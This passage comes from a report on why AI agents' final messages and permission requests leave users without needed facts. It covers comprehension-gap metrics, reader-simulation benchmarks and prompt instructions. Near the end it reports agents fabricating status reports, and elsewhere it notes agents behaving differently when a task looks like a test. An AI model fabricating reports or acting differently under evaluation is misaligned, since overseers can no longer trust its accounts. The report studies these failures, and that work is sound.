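Developers who inspected diffs were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may pay more attention when they have an explanation to assess, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

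The request about the stale table didn't mention the invoices, so the programmer wouldn't have learned about them by reading it more carefully. Reducing the number of prompts may help people who click without reading, but it doesn't supply missing facts. Inattention and missing facts may reinforce each other, since people have little reason to read requests that rarely contain enough information for a decision. The approval rates don't test this conjecture. To find out how often people approve without the relevant facts, researchers would have to compare what the agent had seen with what the prompt contained, then give users the missing facts and ask whether they would still approve.

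Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the classifier by default, so users see fewer routine prompts. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. When a command could discard unsaved changes to a project, the classifier's input now includes whether the project has any. A person deciding whether to approve that command would need the same information.

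When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. The requests that still reach people are therefore more likely to involve serious actions, where a missing fact can do the most damage.

### Advice based on a document the user hasn't read

The same problem can arise outside programming. Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant whether to switch her mortgage to a new lender. The assistant reads the lender's 40-page terms and replies, "You'd save £90 a month, and the repayment clause isn't a problem on your timeline. Shall I apply?"

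The clause imposes a charge of 3% if she repays the loan within three years. The assistant has assumed she will stay in her house longer than that, but she plans to sell next year. On a loan of £200,000, the charge would be £6,000. After a year she would have saved £1,080, so switching would leave her £4,920 worse off. If she says yes, she has authorised the application without knowingly accepting that risk.

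Sending her the full terms would disclose the clause, but she might not find it or see how it applied to her. She needs one sentence: "I'd advise against switching if you might sell within three years, because you'd owe about £6,000 if you did." She could then correct the assistant's assumption without reading the terms. This example is invented, and the studies of programmers and web-browsing agents can't show how common such cases are in financial or medical advice.

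### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. A written request for consent that also covers other matters must be intelligible and in clear, plain language. The person must at least know who will use their data and for what purposes. If an assistant asks a patient whether it may send "the usual file" to an insurer, and she doesn't know the file contains her medical history, her yes would probably not meet this standard.

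The GDPR covers only personal data, and consent is one of several legal grounds for using it. The stale table contains personal data about the company's customers. The programmer's approval isn't consent on their behalf, and the regulation doesn't entitle her to a clear explanation from her coding agent.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. An agent's reports would be difficult to interpret correctly if they referred to things the overseer had never seen, though Article 14 doesn't mention this problem specifically.

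The duty does not yet apply. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted changes to the Act that postpone the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The oversight requirement is unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

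High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that tidies up a database would not normally qualify, so Article 14 will not apply to most of the examples in this section, even after 2027. Dhanorkar and colleagues also point out that such rules are written on the assumption that people can oversee AI, without a detailed examination of what oversight involves in practice. An overseer with a stop button and a full log might still not know when to stop the agent.

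## How to measure whether a reader can follow a message

Most tests of coding agents check the program the agent produces and ignore what it writes to the user. If the shop owner's agent merges her customer lists correctly and then reports that "Bucket C still needs a decision", it gets full marks.

### What task scores and graders miss

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) shows how little a task score can reveal about a written note. The researchers interrupted a coding agent partway through 75 tasks and had other agents finish the work from the same files, some with a summary of the first agent's work and some without. When the successor was Google's Gemma, the summary raised the share of solved tasks only from 42.5% to 44.2%, but it cut the median number of actions and tool outputs from 49 to 33. Without the summary, the successor could usually rediscover what it needed, so the missing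 information added work but hardly affected the score.

Task scores can also miss what people think of an agent. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, and rated the conversations. Their ratings of quality were largely unrelated to the automatic score, which checks whether the agent left the database in the right state.

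Researchers increasingly examine the whole record of an agent's work as well as the result, according to *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026). This reveals faults that a task score doesn't show. In one evaluation described in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), 10.7% of successful runs involved a poor process, such as blind retries or missing checks.

A grader who has read the whole transcript shares the agent's context. The message "Went with option B" seems clear to this grader, who has already read the list of repairs that includes option B. Camerer and colleagues' traders were in the same position when they tried to disregard an earnings figure they had seen. Telling the grader to ignore the transcript probably won't solve this, so it is safer to use a grader who has never seen it.

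### The comprehension gap

One way to measure whether a reader can follow a message is to compare how well readers understand it when they can see the work behind it and when they can't. The difference is the comprehension gap.

A researcher starts by reading the transcript and writing questions about what the agent did, what remains to be done and what the user must decide. For the shop, one question might be "Which address does the merged list keep when the old lists disagree?" It is best to write them before reading the agent's final message, so that they cover what the user needs to know and not just what the agent reported. The questions should also avoid the agent's labels, because asking about "Bucket C, the customers with no e-mail address" would give the reader a definition they were supposed to find in the message.

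The researcher then assigns readers at random to three groups. All of them see the user's original request, which a real user would know. The informed group also gets the message and the transcript, while the fresh group gets the message but not the transcript. The baseline group gets neither, so its score shows how many questions people can answer by guessing. Each person can be in only one group, because someone who has read the transcript can no longer answer as a fresh reader would.

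Suppose there are 20 questions and the average scores are as follows.

| Group | What it reads besides the request | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Message and transcript | 18 | 90% |
| Fresh | Message | 11 | 55% |
| Baseline | Nothing | 6 | 30% |

The comprehension gap is 90% − 55% = 35 percentage points. The informed group correctly answered 12 more questions than people could by guessing (the baseline), and the message alone accounted for 5 of those 12, or 42%. If the baseline had been 11, the same as the fresh group's score, the fresh group would have learned nothing from the message that they couldn't have guessed.

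The gap comes from both references the message doesn't explain and facts it leaves out, since the informed group can find both in the transcript. Of the seven questions in the gap, four might concern unexplained references, such as "option B", and three might concern missing facts, such as the assumption that nobody has placed a new order. Reporting the two counts separately shows whether the agent needs to explain its references or include more facts.

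It also helps to ask the fresh readers whether they found each answer in the message or had to guess. This distinguishes readers who guessed wrongly, and know that something is missing, from those who misread "the clean list" and may act on the mistake without noticing it.

A single message gives only a rough estimate. If these scores came from one reader in each group and the answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about 10 to 60 points. Comparing two agents would therefore require many messages and readers.

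The closest existing test is in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), which uses 56 small text games with hidden rules that Liu built. An agent plays a game once and writes a note of up to 300 characters for the next player, who starts from a different position. A separate model reads only the note and answers a multiple-choice question about each rule, with "the note does not say" as one option. The answers show which rules the note gets right, gets wrong or leaves out.

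By the fifth player, notes written by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol stated about half of the rules correctly, although a note of the same length could hold all of them. The missing rules held later players back. For four of the six models Liu tested, a chain of eight players reached the level that a single agent with its full history had reached after about four games.

Liu concludes that the writers of the notes had mostly left out rules they had not yet worked out, so the curse of knowledge was probably not the main cause. New players who received the full record of earlier games did about as well as an agent that had played all of them. When the writer of each note could consult that record too, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, in the games where they had lost most. A message can therefore score badly because the agent that wrote it didn't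 know something, even if the agent explained everything it knew. On a real task, a researcher could check this by asking the agent the same questions.

Liu also found that several notes contained every rule, but a test model could not reliably win with them until their wording was improved. A researcher could therefore add a practical task to the questions, such as having readers choose the next step.

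Experiments of this kind also work with people. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), researchers at Google randomly gave participants either an original text or a version that a model had simplified. Readers of the simplified version answered 3.9 percentage points more questions correctly. When the text was taken away before the questions, scores fell by up to about 9 points in both groups, but the advantage remained about the same. When testing an agent's report, it makes sense to leave it on the screen, because a real user would have it there too.

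*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes an exercise any user can do. The user saves a handoff note, opens a new session with only that note from the conversation, and checks whether the agent can name the finished work, the open issues and the next check. This can find gaps but doesn't measure them, because there is no informed group or baseline for comparison.

### Counting unseen references

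For the second measure, which requires no questions, a researcher lists every phrase in the message that refers to a particular thing, such as a file, a test run, an earlier decision or an invented label. The researcher then marks each phrase as explained in the message, previously shown to the user, or unseen. The measure is the share of phrases that are unseen. If a message has 14 such phrases, of which 6 are explained, 3 previously shown and 5 unseen, the share is 5/14, or 36%.

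Marking a phrase as "previously shown" requires a record of what the harness displayed, not just the transcript. Recording how long ago the phrase appeared also helps, since the user may have forgotten it.

*TriQua* (2026), a method for checking facts in text, includes a similar test of whether a sentence makes sense outside its source. A model looks for phrases such as "the study" and checks whether the sentence identifies the study. References to well-known things, such as the Moon, are exempt. A sentence fails if the source identifies the study but the sentence does not, and passes if the source is equally vague. Passing these vague sentences is reasonable in fact-checking because the source is at fault. It would be too lenient for agents' reports, because a phrase that even the transcript doesn't explain is no use to the reader.

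Researchers also have to agree on what counts as one phrase. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) points out that more than one stretch of text can correctly mark the same ambiguity. "The flake from run 3" could count as one unseen reference or as two, "the flake" and "run 3". Counting it as two would change the result from 5 of 14 (36%) to 6 of 15 (40%). Two people should therefore mark the same messages independently and report how often they agree.

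In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) did this kind of sorting on a large scale. They had eight models write 77,004 search queries for people who had read only a short description of what they wanted to know. One query, for someone worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain, mentioned "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", a term the person would probably learn only from the results. An automatic procedure flagged concepts in the models' queries that appeared in relevant documents but not in the description or any human-written query. These made up 7.4% of the non-generic concepts.

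When they prompted the models to write as experts, the share of flagged concepts fell from 6.8% to 5.6%, but the proportion of queries with at least one flagged concept rose from 33.5% to 41.5%. The experts' queries were longer, so each flagged concept was a smaller share of the total. An agent could lower its unseen share in the same way. If it added 11 well-explained phrases to the message with 14, the share would fall from 36% to 20%, but the message would still contain the same five unseen references. Researchers should therefore report the number of unseen references as well as the share.

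People who checked 220 of the flagged concepts judged that 45.5% would have required research, or 68.2% including concepts that someone might know from personal experience. Ma and colleagues found that different models' labels agreed closely with each other (0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but only weakly with people's labels (0.21 to 0.37). Two reader models in Liu's study also agreed on 91% of their judgements, which shows that the method is consistent but not that the models read the notes as people would.

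A count of unseen references also misses some serious omissions. For example, "It's safe to delete the old lists" might contain no unseen references, but it hides an assumption about new orders. The comprehension gap could reveal that assumption if one of the questions covered it.

### Using models as readers

Recruiting people to read every message is slow and expensive, so developers may want to use models instead. A model that hasn't been given the transcript has no list of repairs, so it can be a reasonable test of whether a message explains option B. It is a less reliable stand-in for the shop owner when a message contains jargon, because it can interpret terms like "commit" and "race condition" and may correctly guess that "dropped the shim" means removing a temporary workaround. The no-message baseline doesn't correct for this, because the model can make that guess only after reading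 the message.

Telling a model to read like a beginner might not help much. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 20 models questions from medical, reading and maths exams, along with the correct answers, and compared their estimates of how difficult students would find each question with real students' results. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that a model ranked the questions exactly as the students' results did, the average was 0.28. It ranged from 0.13 for medicine to 0.41 for the maths section of the SAT, an American college admission test. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The more advanced models tended to underestimate the difficulty.

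The models also took the exams. In medicine, at least nine in ten models answered 70% of the hardest third of questions correctly. When the researchers prompted the models to act as weak students, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than 1%. Li and colleagues call this a curse of knowledge. Averaging GPT-5's difficulty estimates across several student roles improved its score to 0.47, but the researchers attribute the improvement to averaging out noise, not to successful imitation of students.

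*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that a newer model, GPT-5.4, similarly tended to underestimate the difficulty of reading and writing questions. GPT-4.1 again did best. An exam question differs from a status report because students can see all of it and still not know the answer. These studies therefore cast more doubt on whether models can judge jargon than on whether they can notice a missing fact.

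Asking a model to rate a message for clarity is riskier than asking it questions about the content. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations that model judges rated highly gave people no advantage over learning by themselves, while short explanations by experts did help people who started out stronger. The judges' criteria did not penalise complexity. These results were exploratory and came from small groups within the study, but they show that a high rating doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help people learn.

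Models that play users throughout a conversation have other faults. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 of them with human customers and found the simulated users too cooperative and too uniform. They tended to give all their information at once and showed little uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course instead of objecting. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. Most of these models are now old, but *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found large differences from real users among 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. A simulated user who never objects to a confusing message would make an agent's messages look clearer than they are.

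The practical solution is to use models for most of the reading and give people a random sample of the same messages and questions. If the models' scores don't predict the people's scores, they don't measure whether a person can follow the messages.

### Expertise, reading time and suspicion of a test

A comprehension gap measured in a test applies only to the kind of reader tested. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KnowSim*, tested how well assistants fit explanations to beginners, intermediate users and advanced users. Their simulated user has a map of the concepts in a topic and can't learn a concept until it has some grasp of that concept's prerequisites. Too many unfamiliar concepts at once slow its learning. To check the simulator, they collected 705 conversations with real people. The simulator's comparisons agreed with people's on which assistant did better in 73% to 74% of cases,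 where chance would give 50%. Agreement was highest for beginners.

They then tested nine models, and the best one depended on the user. DeepSeek V4 taught beginners the most but had the second-highest overload score for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro overloaded beginners the least and was the best overall for advanced users, but ranked only sixth for how much beginners learned. Across all the models, 65% of the concepts explained to beginners were too advanced or came when the user was already overloaded. For advanced users, 89% of the explanations were redundant, and an average across all users would hide both problems.

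Telling a model who will read its text doesn't guarantee that the text will suit them. In *ELI-Why* (2025), people correctly identified GPT-4's intended education level only about half the time. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) tested explanations of a system's recommendations and found that specifying the reader's expertise affected their readability less than giving the model information about the system did. Testers should therefore recruit the intended readers and report results for each group. For the shop's agent, that means recruiting shop owners as well as programmers.

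A longer message can raise test scores even if many readers may not finish it in practice. Suppose an agent replaces a message of 80 words with one of 1,200, and the fresh group's score rises from 11 to 17. Participants who are paid to read will probably finish it, but a busy shop owner may stop after the first paragraph. The researchers should report how long people took, and could also record how many questions they can answer after one minute of reading. Reading time can't replace the questions, though. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) notes that the time developers spend looking at code doesn't show whether they understood it.

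The agent may also behave differently if a task looks like a test, and even an artificial task might make it more careful. Telling it "your report will go to someone who has seen none of this work" is a useful instruction, but the resulting report is poor evidence of what the agent normally writes. It is better to collect messages from ordinary sessions, with the users' permission, and choose the sample afterwards.

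### Benchmarks in which one party knows more

Several benchmarks give agents different information and test whether they can share it. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025), agents with different private information try to solve a task together. Depending on the rules, they can volunteer information, ask for it, do both or do neither. The last condition is a baseline, like the baseline group in the comprehension test.

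*Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) divides a bomb-defusal puzzle among three agents. One can see the bomb but can't hear, another has the manual but can communicate only through hand emoji, and the third can cut wires but can't see. Across seven models, teams defused the bomb in 49% of 1,512 games, with success rates from 20% to 86%. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 90% of the puzzles when a single agent had all the information and could cut the wires itself, but a team of three solved only 41% of the same puzzles. This 49-point difference resembles a comprehension gap because it measures how much worse the model did when it had to communicate.

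The researchers attributed about 60% of the 771 losses to communication. Sometimes an agent told a fact to a teammate who didn't need it and never told the one who did. Agents also tried to speak to the teammate who couldn't hear, even though their instructions described everyone's limits. But the team scores partly reflect the settings, since three of the seven models played without hidden reasoning. When the researchers turned it on for one of the three, Qwen-3.8-Flash, the model's success rate rose from 20% to 60%. Hand emoji can also convey much less than a written report.

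*GPTNT* (2026) uses a similar game in which one model has the manual and another sees the bomb, with a single-agent version for comparison. It found that models struggle to recognise when a partner's information is ambiguous or made up. This is another reason to be cautious about using models as fresh readers, because they may settle on one meaning of an unclear phrase without noticing the others.

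Other benchmarks test related abilities. SoMBench, from *ZenGen* (2026), controls what each character in a story can know, and the best of 20 models got 72% of its questions right. In *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a simulated user reveals requirements to a coding agent over time, and the agent has to meet them. The benchmark checks separately that each requirement reaches the agent unchanged, because a good result alone wouldn't prove that it had. A test of agents' reports needs a similar check that the facts reach the user.

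As of December 2026, there seems to be no standard benchmark that measures whether people who have seen none of an agent's work can follow its final message. Existing studies each cover only part of such a test. Liu tests notes with questions, but the readers are models and the notes are about games. Google's trial has human readers but no agents. Companies may run such tests privately, but without a public benchmark it is hard to check whether a new model writes clearer reports than the last one.

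### Signals in usage logs

Companies that run agents also have records of what users write back. A reply such as "what do you mean by Bucket C?" is direct evidence that a message was unclear to its actual reader. A company could search for such replies, check by hand that they refer to something in the agent's last message, and report them as a share of all final messages. The data comes from real users doing real work, and the agent has no special reason to suspect a test.

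Logs record only what users type, so they can miss confusion. O'Brien and colleagues, in their study of programming chats, were less confident about misconceptions involving the context window, which probably show up less clearly in conversation. A shop owner who misunderstands the phrase "the clean list" in an assistant's message won't ask what it means, and one who finds a report baffling may close it. If the share of "what do you mean" replies falls after an update, the messages may have become clearer, or users may have stopped asking.

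## Instructions, interfaces and test readers that reduce the failure

Developers who build on a model usually can't retrain it, but they can change what they tell it about its readers, change what the harness shows those readers, and have a second model read a message before the user does.

### Telling the model what the user can't see

The simplest instruction tells the model what the user can see. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes a full prompt for the company's coding agent, which states, "The user does not command execution outputs", evidently missing the word "see" after "not". The prompt then tells the model to relay the important details or summarise the key lines when users ask for a command's output. Without this instruction, a model might run the command, receive 300 lines of output and reply "There you go" to a user who can see none of them. The same sentence appears in the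 prompt for an earlier model, reproduced in Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md*.

The OpenAI prompt also tells the model to give a file's path every time it mentions the file, and to avoid the words "above" and "below". A reader who starts halfway down a message can then tell which file a sentence is about.

For products that hide tool output, Anthropic advises developers to send Fable 5.1 a short note after each hidden output, stating that only the model can see that output and that it must put anything the user needs to read in its reply. These notes partly make up for agents' usual lack of a record of what is on the user's screen. However, the system clears each note when the next message in the user role arrives, and tool outputs count as such messages. After ten hidden outputs, the model has only the note about the tenth. If a product hides all tool output, its developer could instead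 say so once in the permanent instructions.

Claude Code gives its models similar notices. In a display setting called focus mode, a notice tells the model that users see only its final text. Another prompt tells the model not to put a colon before a tool call, because the harness may hide the call and the user would then see "Let me check the settings file:" with nothing after it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat apps but not for Claude Code. The software company Piebald extracts them from each release, and its *Claude Code System Prompts* listed more than 500 in June 2026, with a one-line description of each.

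Notices like these have a good chance of working because each states a specific fact, and specific facts helped models far more than general advice did in the SimpleToM experiments. A note that the user can't see the last test run identifies exactly what the model has to explain, which general advice such as "Remember that the user may lack context" does not.

### Rules for the final message

Even if the model has information about what was on the screen, it still has to decide what to write. Anthropic's suggested instruction for Fable 5 therefore describes the reader. If the model has been working for a while without the user watching, the user first sees any of that work in the final message. Under this instruction, the message should open with the outcome, then give the one or two things the model needs from the user, explaining each as if it were new. Opening with the outcome keeps the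 message from merely continuing the agent's train of thought.

Shorthand is still fine in the text between tool calls, which Anthropic regards as the model thinking out loud. But the model should leave terms it coined there out of the final message unless it introduces them again. That includes terms like "case 2", which a rule against undefined terms might miss because the model did define them, in a note that the user received only as a summary.

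Some of the Claude Code prompts that Piebald lists apply the same idea to text that outlasts the conversation. One tells the model not to refer to passing details of the task in code comments, which would rule out "as discussed". Another tells it to convert relative dates to absolute ones when it saves notes about a project, so that a model reading a note in a new session months later won't have to work out what "yesterday" meant.

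Anthropic warns against having Fable 5 share its background with the user by including its reasoning in the message, because instructions to repeat or explain hidden reasoning in a reply can trigger a refusal and pass the request to an older model. Also, few users would want to read the reasoning from an hour of work.

### Rewriting the message about option B

The invented message from the start of this report read:

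> Went with option B. The flake from run 3 was the same race, so I dropped the shim.

Under Anthropic's rules, and with some further invented details, the agent might have written:

> The tests should no longer fail at random. They sometimes failed because the program read its settings before another process had finished saving them. The program now waits for the save to finish, both when it starts (start.py) and when a user logs in (login.py), and the tests have passed 50 times in a row since I made that change. I also deleted some temporary code that I had added to rerun failed tests while I looked for the cause. You don't need to do anything.

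| Original phrase | What replaces it | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|
| "Went with option B" | The program now waits for the save to finish | A chance to object, for example if waiting would make logging in too slow |
| "The flake from run 3" | The mention of login.py | The place where the second fault was |
| "was the same race" | The program read its settings before another process had saved them | A cause that a programmer can check |
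| "so I dropped the shim" | Temporary code that reran failed tests, now deleted | The knowledge that no stopgap remains in the program |
| Nothing | 50 passes in a row | Evidence that the problem has gone |

The last row gives the user enough information to disagree with the agent. If the tests used to fail one time in 20, they would pass 50 consecutive runs by luck about 8% of the time even without a fix (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08), so a cautious user might ask for more runs. In the original message, the agent didn't even claim that the tests now passed.

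The new version also leaves out the two rejected repairs and the run number, because neither would change what the user does next.

At 85 words, it is nearly five times as long as the original, but most of the extra length is for a reader who doesn't program. A programmer who had been away could manage with this:

> I fixed the flaky tests. They sometimes failed because start.py and login.py could read the settings before another process had saved them. Both files now wait for the save. The tests have since passed 50 runs without a failure, and I removed my temporary retry code.

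This version has 30 words, only 12 more than the original, and doesn't refer to anything the reader hasn't seen. Everyone who missed the work needs to know what happened, but only some readers need the technical terms explained.

### Progress messages and exact delivery

Progress messages can supply some of the missing context while the agent works. For tasks with several steps, OpenAI recommends that GPT-5.5 send one or two sentences before its first tool call, acknowledging the request and stating the first step. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* that OpenAI's Codex app does this, and that it made long tasks feel less as if the model had crashed. Such a message also lets the user stop an agent that has misread the request.

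For Fable 5.1, Anthropic suggests a similar opening line, brief updates during the work, and a closing recap that makes sense to someone who reads only the last message.

OpenAI advised developers moving to GPT-5.3-Codex to remove all requests for plans and status updates, because these could make the model stop before it had finished. In the same guide, OpenAI described this model's updates as more informative than those of earlier versions and said that developers could shape them with prompts. Developers therefore have to test any request for updates on the model they use.

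Some models' notes between tool calls reach the user only as summaries. For these models, a developer can add a tool that Anthropic calls send_to_user, whose only input is the message to display. When the model calls it, the harness displays the message and returns an acknowledgement, and the model continues working. The message arrives intact because Anthropic's system never summarises tool inputs. Anthropic recommends the tool for drafts and code that the user needs exactly as written, updates with specific numbers, and answers to questions the user asks while the model is working.

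Fable 5 rarely calls this tool unless the developer's instructions also specify when to use it. Anthropic doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that the model's ordinary notes already look, in its context, like messages to the user, so nothing there indicates that a separate tool is needed. The instructions should also limit the tool to content meant for the user, since an agent that sends all its narration this way would make the important messages hard to find. The tool delivers messages exactly as written, so it doesn't make an unclear one, such as "Went with option B", any clearer.

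### Links to evidence and better permission requests

The OpenAI prompt has the model format file paths as clickable links, with an optional line number. A link to line 42 of login.py lets a programmer check a claim about the code in seconds. A file link is less useful for checking a claim about an event, such as 50 passing runs, because the evidence is in tool output. A harness could number the tool outputs and let the model link to those as well.

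In a small experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught more wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions than with links to evidence. This may be because links help readers check the claims in a message, but a mistaken assumption may not be stated there.

Permission requests could have required fields. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) advises developers to use tool design instead of examples to guide the newest models. In a to-do list tool, for instance, the permitted statuses (pending, in progress and completed) suggest how to use the tool.

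A permission tool could likewise require the model to state what a command will delete, what still uses it and whether the user can undo the deletion. The agent that wanted to delete "the stale table" would then have had to state what still used the table. It had read the settings file forty minutes earlier, so it would probably have mentioned the invoicing service. This proposal is untested, and a model could answer with a guess. An existing instruction for Fable 5 might reduce that risk by telling the model to check, before running any command that changes a system's state, that the evidence supports that specific action.

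### Testing a draft on a fresh reader

Writers who can't set aside what they know can ask someone without that knowledge to read their draft. Anthropic's *doc-coauthoring*, a set of instructions that Claude can load when a user wants help with a document, ends with such a test. Claude first collects the relevant context from the user, and they draft and revise the text section by section. A new instance of Claude without this context then reads the result. Smithery's *doc coauthoring*, which contains a copy of the instructions, explains that the test catches things that make sense to the authors but might confuse others.

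If the harness offers subagents, Claude can run the test itself. Otherwise the user does it by hand, as Mintlify's *doc coauthoring* describes. Claude suggests five to ten questions that readers might ask. The user opens a new conversation, pastes in the document and asks those questions, then asks about ambiguities, contradictions and what the document takes for granted. The user reports any problems in the original conversation, where Claude revises the document. The document is ready when the test reader consistently answers correctly and finds no new gaps.

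The procedure is for documents, but a harness could apply it to an agent's final message. It would give a new instance the user's original request and the draft, and ask it what has changed and what each term refers to. Given the original message about the tests, the new instance should report that it can't identify option B, run 3, the other race or the shim. After the agent revises the message, the harness should use another new instance, because the first may have picked up clues from the earlier draft.

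The agent must not tell the test reader what the text is meant to convey. Asking "Does this explain that we fixed the bug by waiting for the settings file?" gives away the answer.

The instance that suggests the questions also helped to write the document, so its questions may miss whatever it overlooked. The check for assumptions partly remedies this. Given "It's safe to delete the old lists", a fresh reader might point out that this is true only if the new list contains everything in the old ones, including recent orders. Jargon is harder to catch, since a model can understand terms that the shop owner can't.

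Anthropic reports that, for Fable 5, separate verifier subagents with fresh context tend to be better than self-critique at checking whether work meets its specification. It gives no similar result for readability. Using a test reader also takes time and tokens, which is reasonable after a night's work but makes little sense for a two-line answer.

### Briefing subagents

A subagent that starts with an empty context is like a fresh reader, except that it has to act on what it reads. If the brief is only "Fix the login bug", the subagent may fix a different bug and report success. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users to specify the scope of the work and the output they want. According to Piebald, Claude Code also gives the model guidelines on briefing subagents and examples of self-contained briefs.

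Willison has published a brief that Claude Code wrote for a subagent. He had asked Claude Code to highlight individual changed characters on a page of his blog that compares versions of a text, and the subagent was sent to find the page's existing code. The brief named the kind of site, listed four things to find, and suggested folders and search terms, but it didn't mention the highlighting. Leaving this out was reasonable for a search, but a subagent asked to recommend a design would have needed to know the purpose.

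In the shop, the agent told its subagent to repair the remaining postcodes "the same way as the first batch". A better brief would be: "In customers.csv, 37 postcodes have lost their space. Put it back before the last three characters, so that SW1A1AA becomes SW1A 1AA. If a postcode is still invalid, leave it alone and list it in your report." This brief explains the method and what to do if it fails, so the subagent doesn't need any information about the first batch.

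Claude Code can also start a fork, a subagent that inherits the main agent's context. A fork's context already includes how the main agent repaired the first batch, so a short brief is enough. Because it has that context, a fork would be no use as a fresh reader.

### Evidence that instructions work

Anthropic says its communication instruction for Fable 5 mitigates the problem, but gives no figures. The company found earlier, with Mythos Preview, that prompting could steer the style, although by the model's own account its default kept returning. Users of later models have had mixed results. OpenAI optimised its Codex prompt against internal tests of correctness, completeness, quality, tool use and readiness to act. Its list doesn't mention whether users can follow the final message.

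In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The company had found that the old prompt constrained the models too much and sometimes conflicted with other instructions. Coding evaluations can't show whether the agent's messages became harder to follow. Measuring that would require running the same tasks with and without the removed instructions and comparing how well readers new to the work understood the agent's reports.

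One of the changes could make things worse. The old prompt told the model to write no code comments by default, and the new one tells it to match the surrounding code, including its naming and how heavily it uses comments. In a well-kept project, this should discourage invented labels. But in the hobby app, where the agent had already written three lines of comment for each line of code, it would tell the agent to keep commenting that heavily.

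Anthropic reports a stronger result for an instruction against a different failure, fabricated status reports. The instruction tells Fable 5 to check each claim in a progress report against a tool result from the session and to flag anything unverified. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated fabricated reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. A true report can still be unclear, so a developer who wants reports to be true and clear needs both instructions.

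### Costs and replies

The rewritten message about the tests took 85 words instead of 18. If an agent explained a whole night's work in that much detail, its report would probably be too long for readers to finish. Anthropic therefore wants the model to leave out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, and to explain the rest in full sentences rather than fragments. If the model still has to choose between being brief and being clear, it should be clear.

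Selecting what to report also carries a risk, because the model has to predict what will matter to the reader. An agent without information about the shop's three new orders might leave out its assumption that there were none. It is safer to include any assumption that would change the conclusion if it were wrong. Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 a narrower instruction, which is to state in its summary how it interpreted an ambiguous task.

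General instructions to be brief can lead an assistant to leave out context the reader needs. In Anthropic's chat apps, the prompt for Fable 5.1 includes instructions to keep replies brief and focused, and to explain things with a high-level summary unless the user specifically requests more depth. This suits chat, where the user can ask a follow-up question at once, but someone who reads a report the next morning may need another session to get the missing detail.

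Explanations can also slow experts down. In 2003, the educational psychologist Slava Kalyuga and colleagues described the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners stops helping, or even does harm, as learners gain knowledge. In experiments with trainee electricians, beginners learned more from wiring diagrams with explanatory text, but more experienced trainees did better with the diagram alone. The usual explanation is that experts still have to read the text and match it to what they already know, which uses up working memory. These were studies of learning, so they don't measure how much a programmer loses by reading an unnecessary clause about race conditions, but they are a good reason not to give every reader the beginner's version. Putting the outcome first also helps, since an expert can stop reading early.

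Choosing the right version requires information about the reader, which may be wrong. Claude Code can save notes about a user's role and knowledge. If it recorded "new to databases" after one basic question, it might keep explaining what a table is to that user for months.

Developers' instructions can also contain false guesses. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco describes finding a hidden instruction in Claude Code that told the model he was not watching and couldn't answer questions, although he was working in manual mode. He added a counter-instruction to his settings file.

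Anthropic recommends that wording to developers to make Fable 5.1 finish its tasks, and says that the opening sentence, about the user not watching, accounts for much of the effect. It also warns that the instruction can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. An agent told that its user is away may write a fuller final report, but it may also stop asking questions, which are the easiest way to find out what the user knows. A harness that can detect whether the user is present should give the model that information instead of always saying the user is away.

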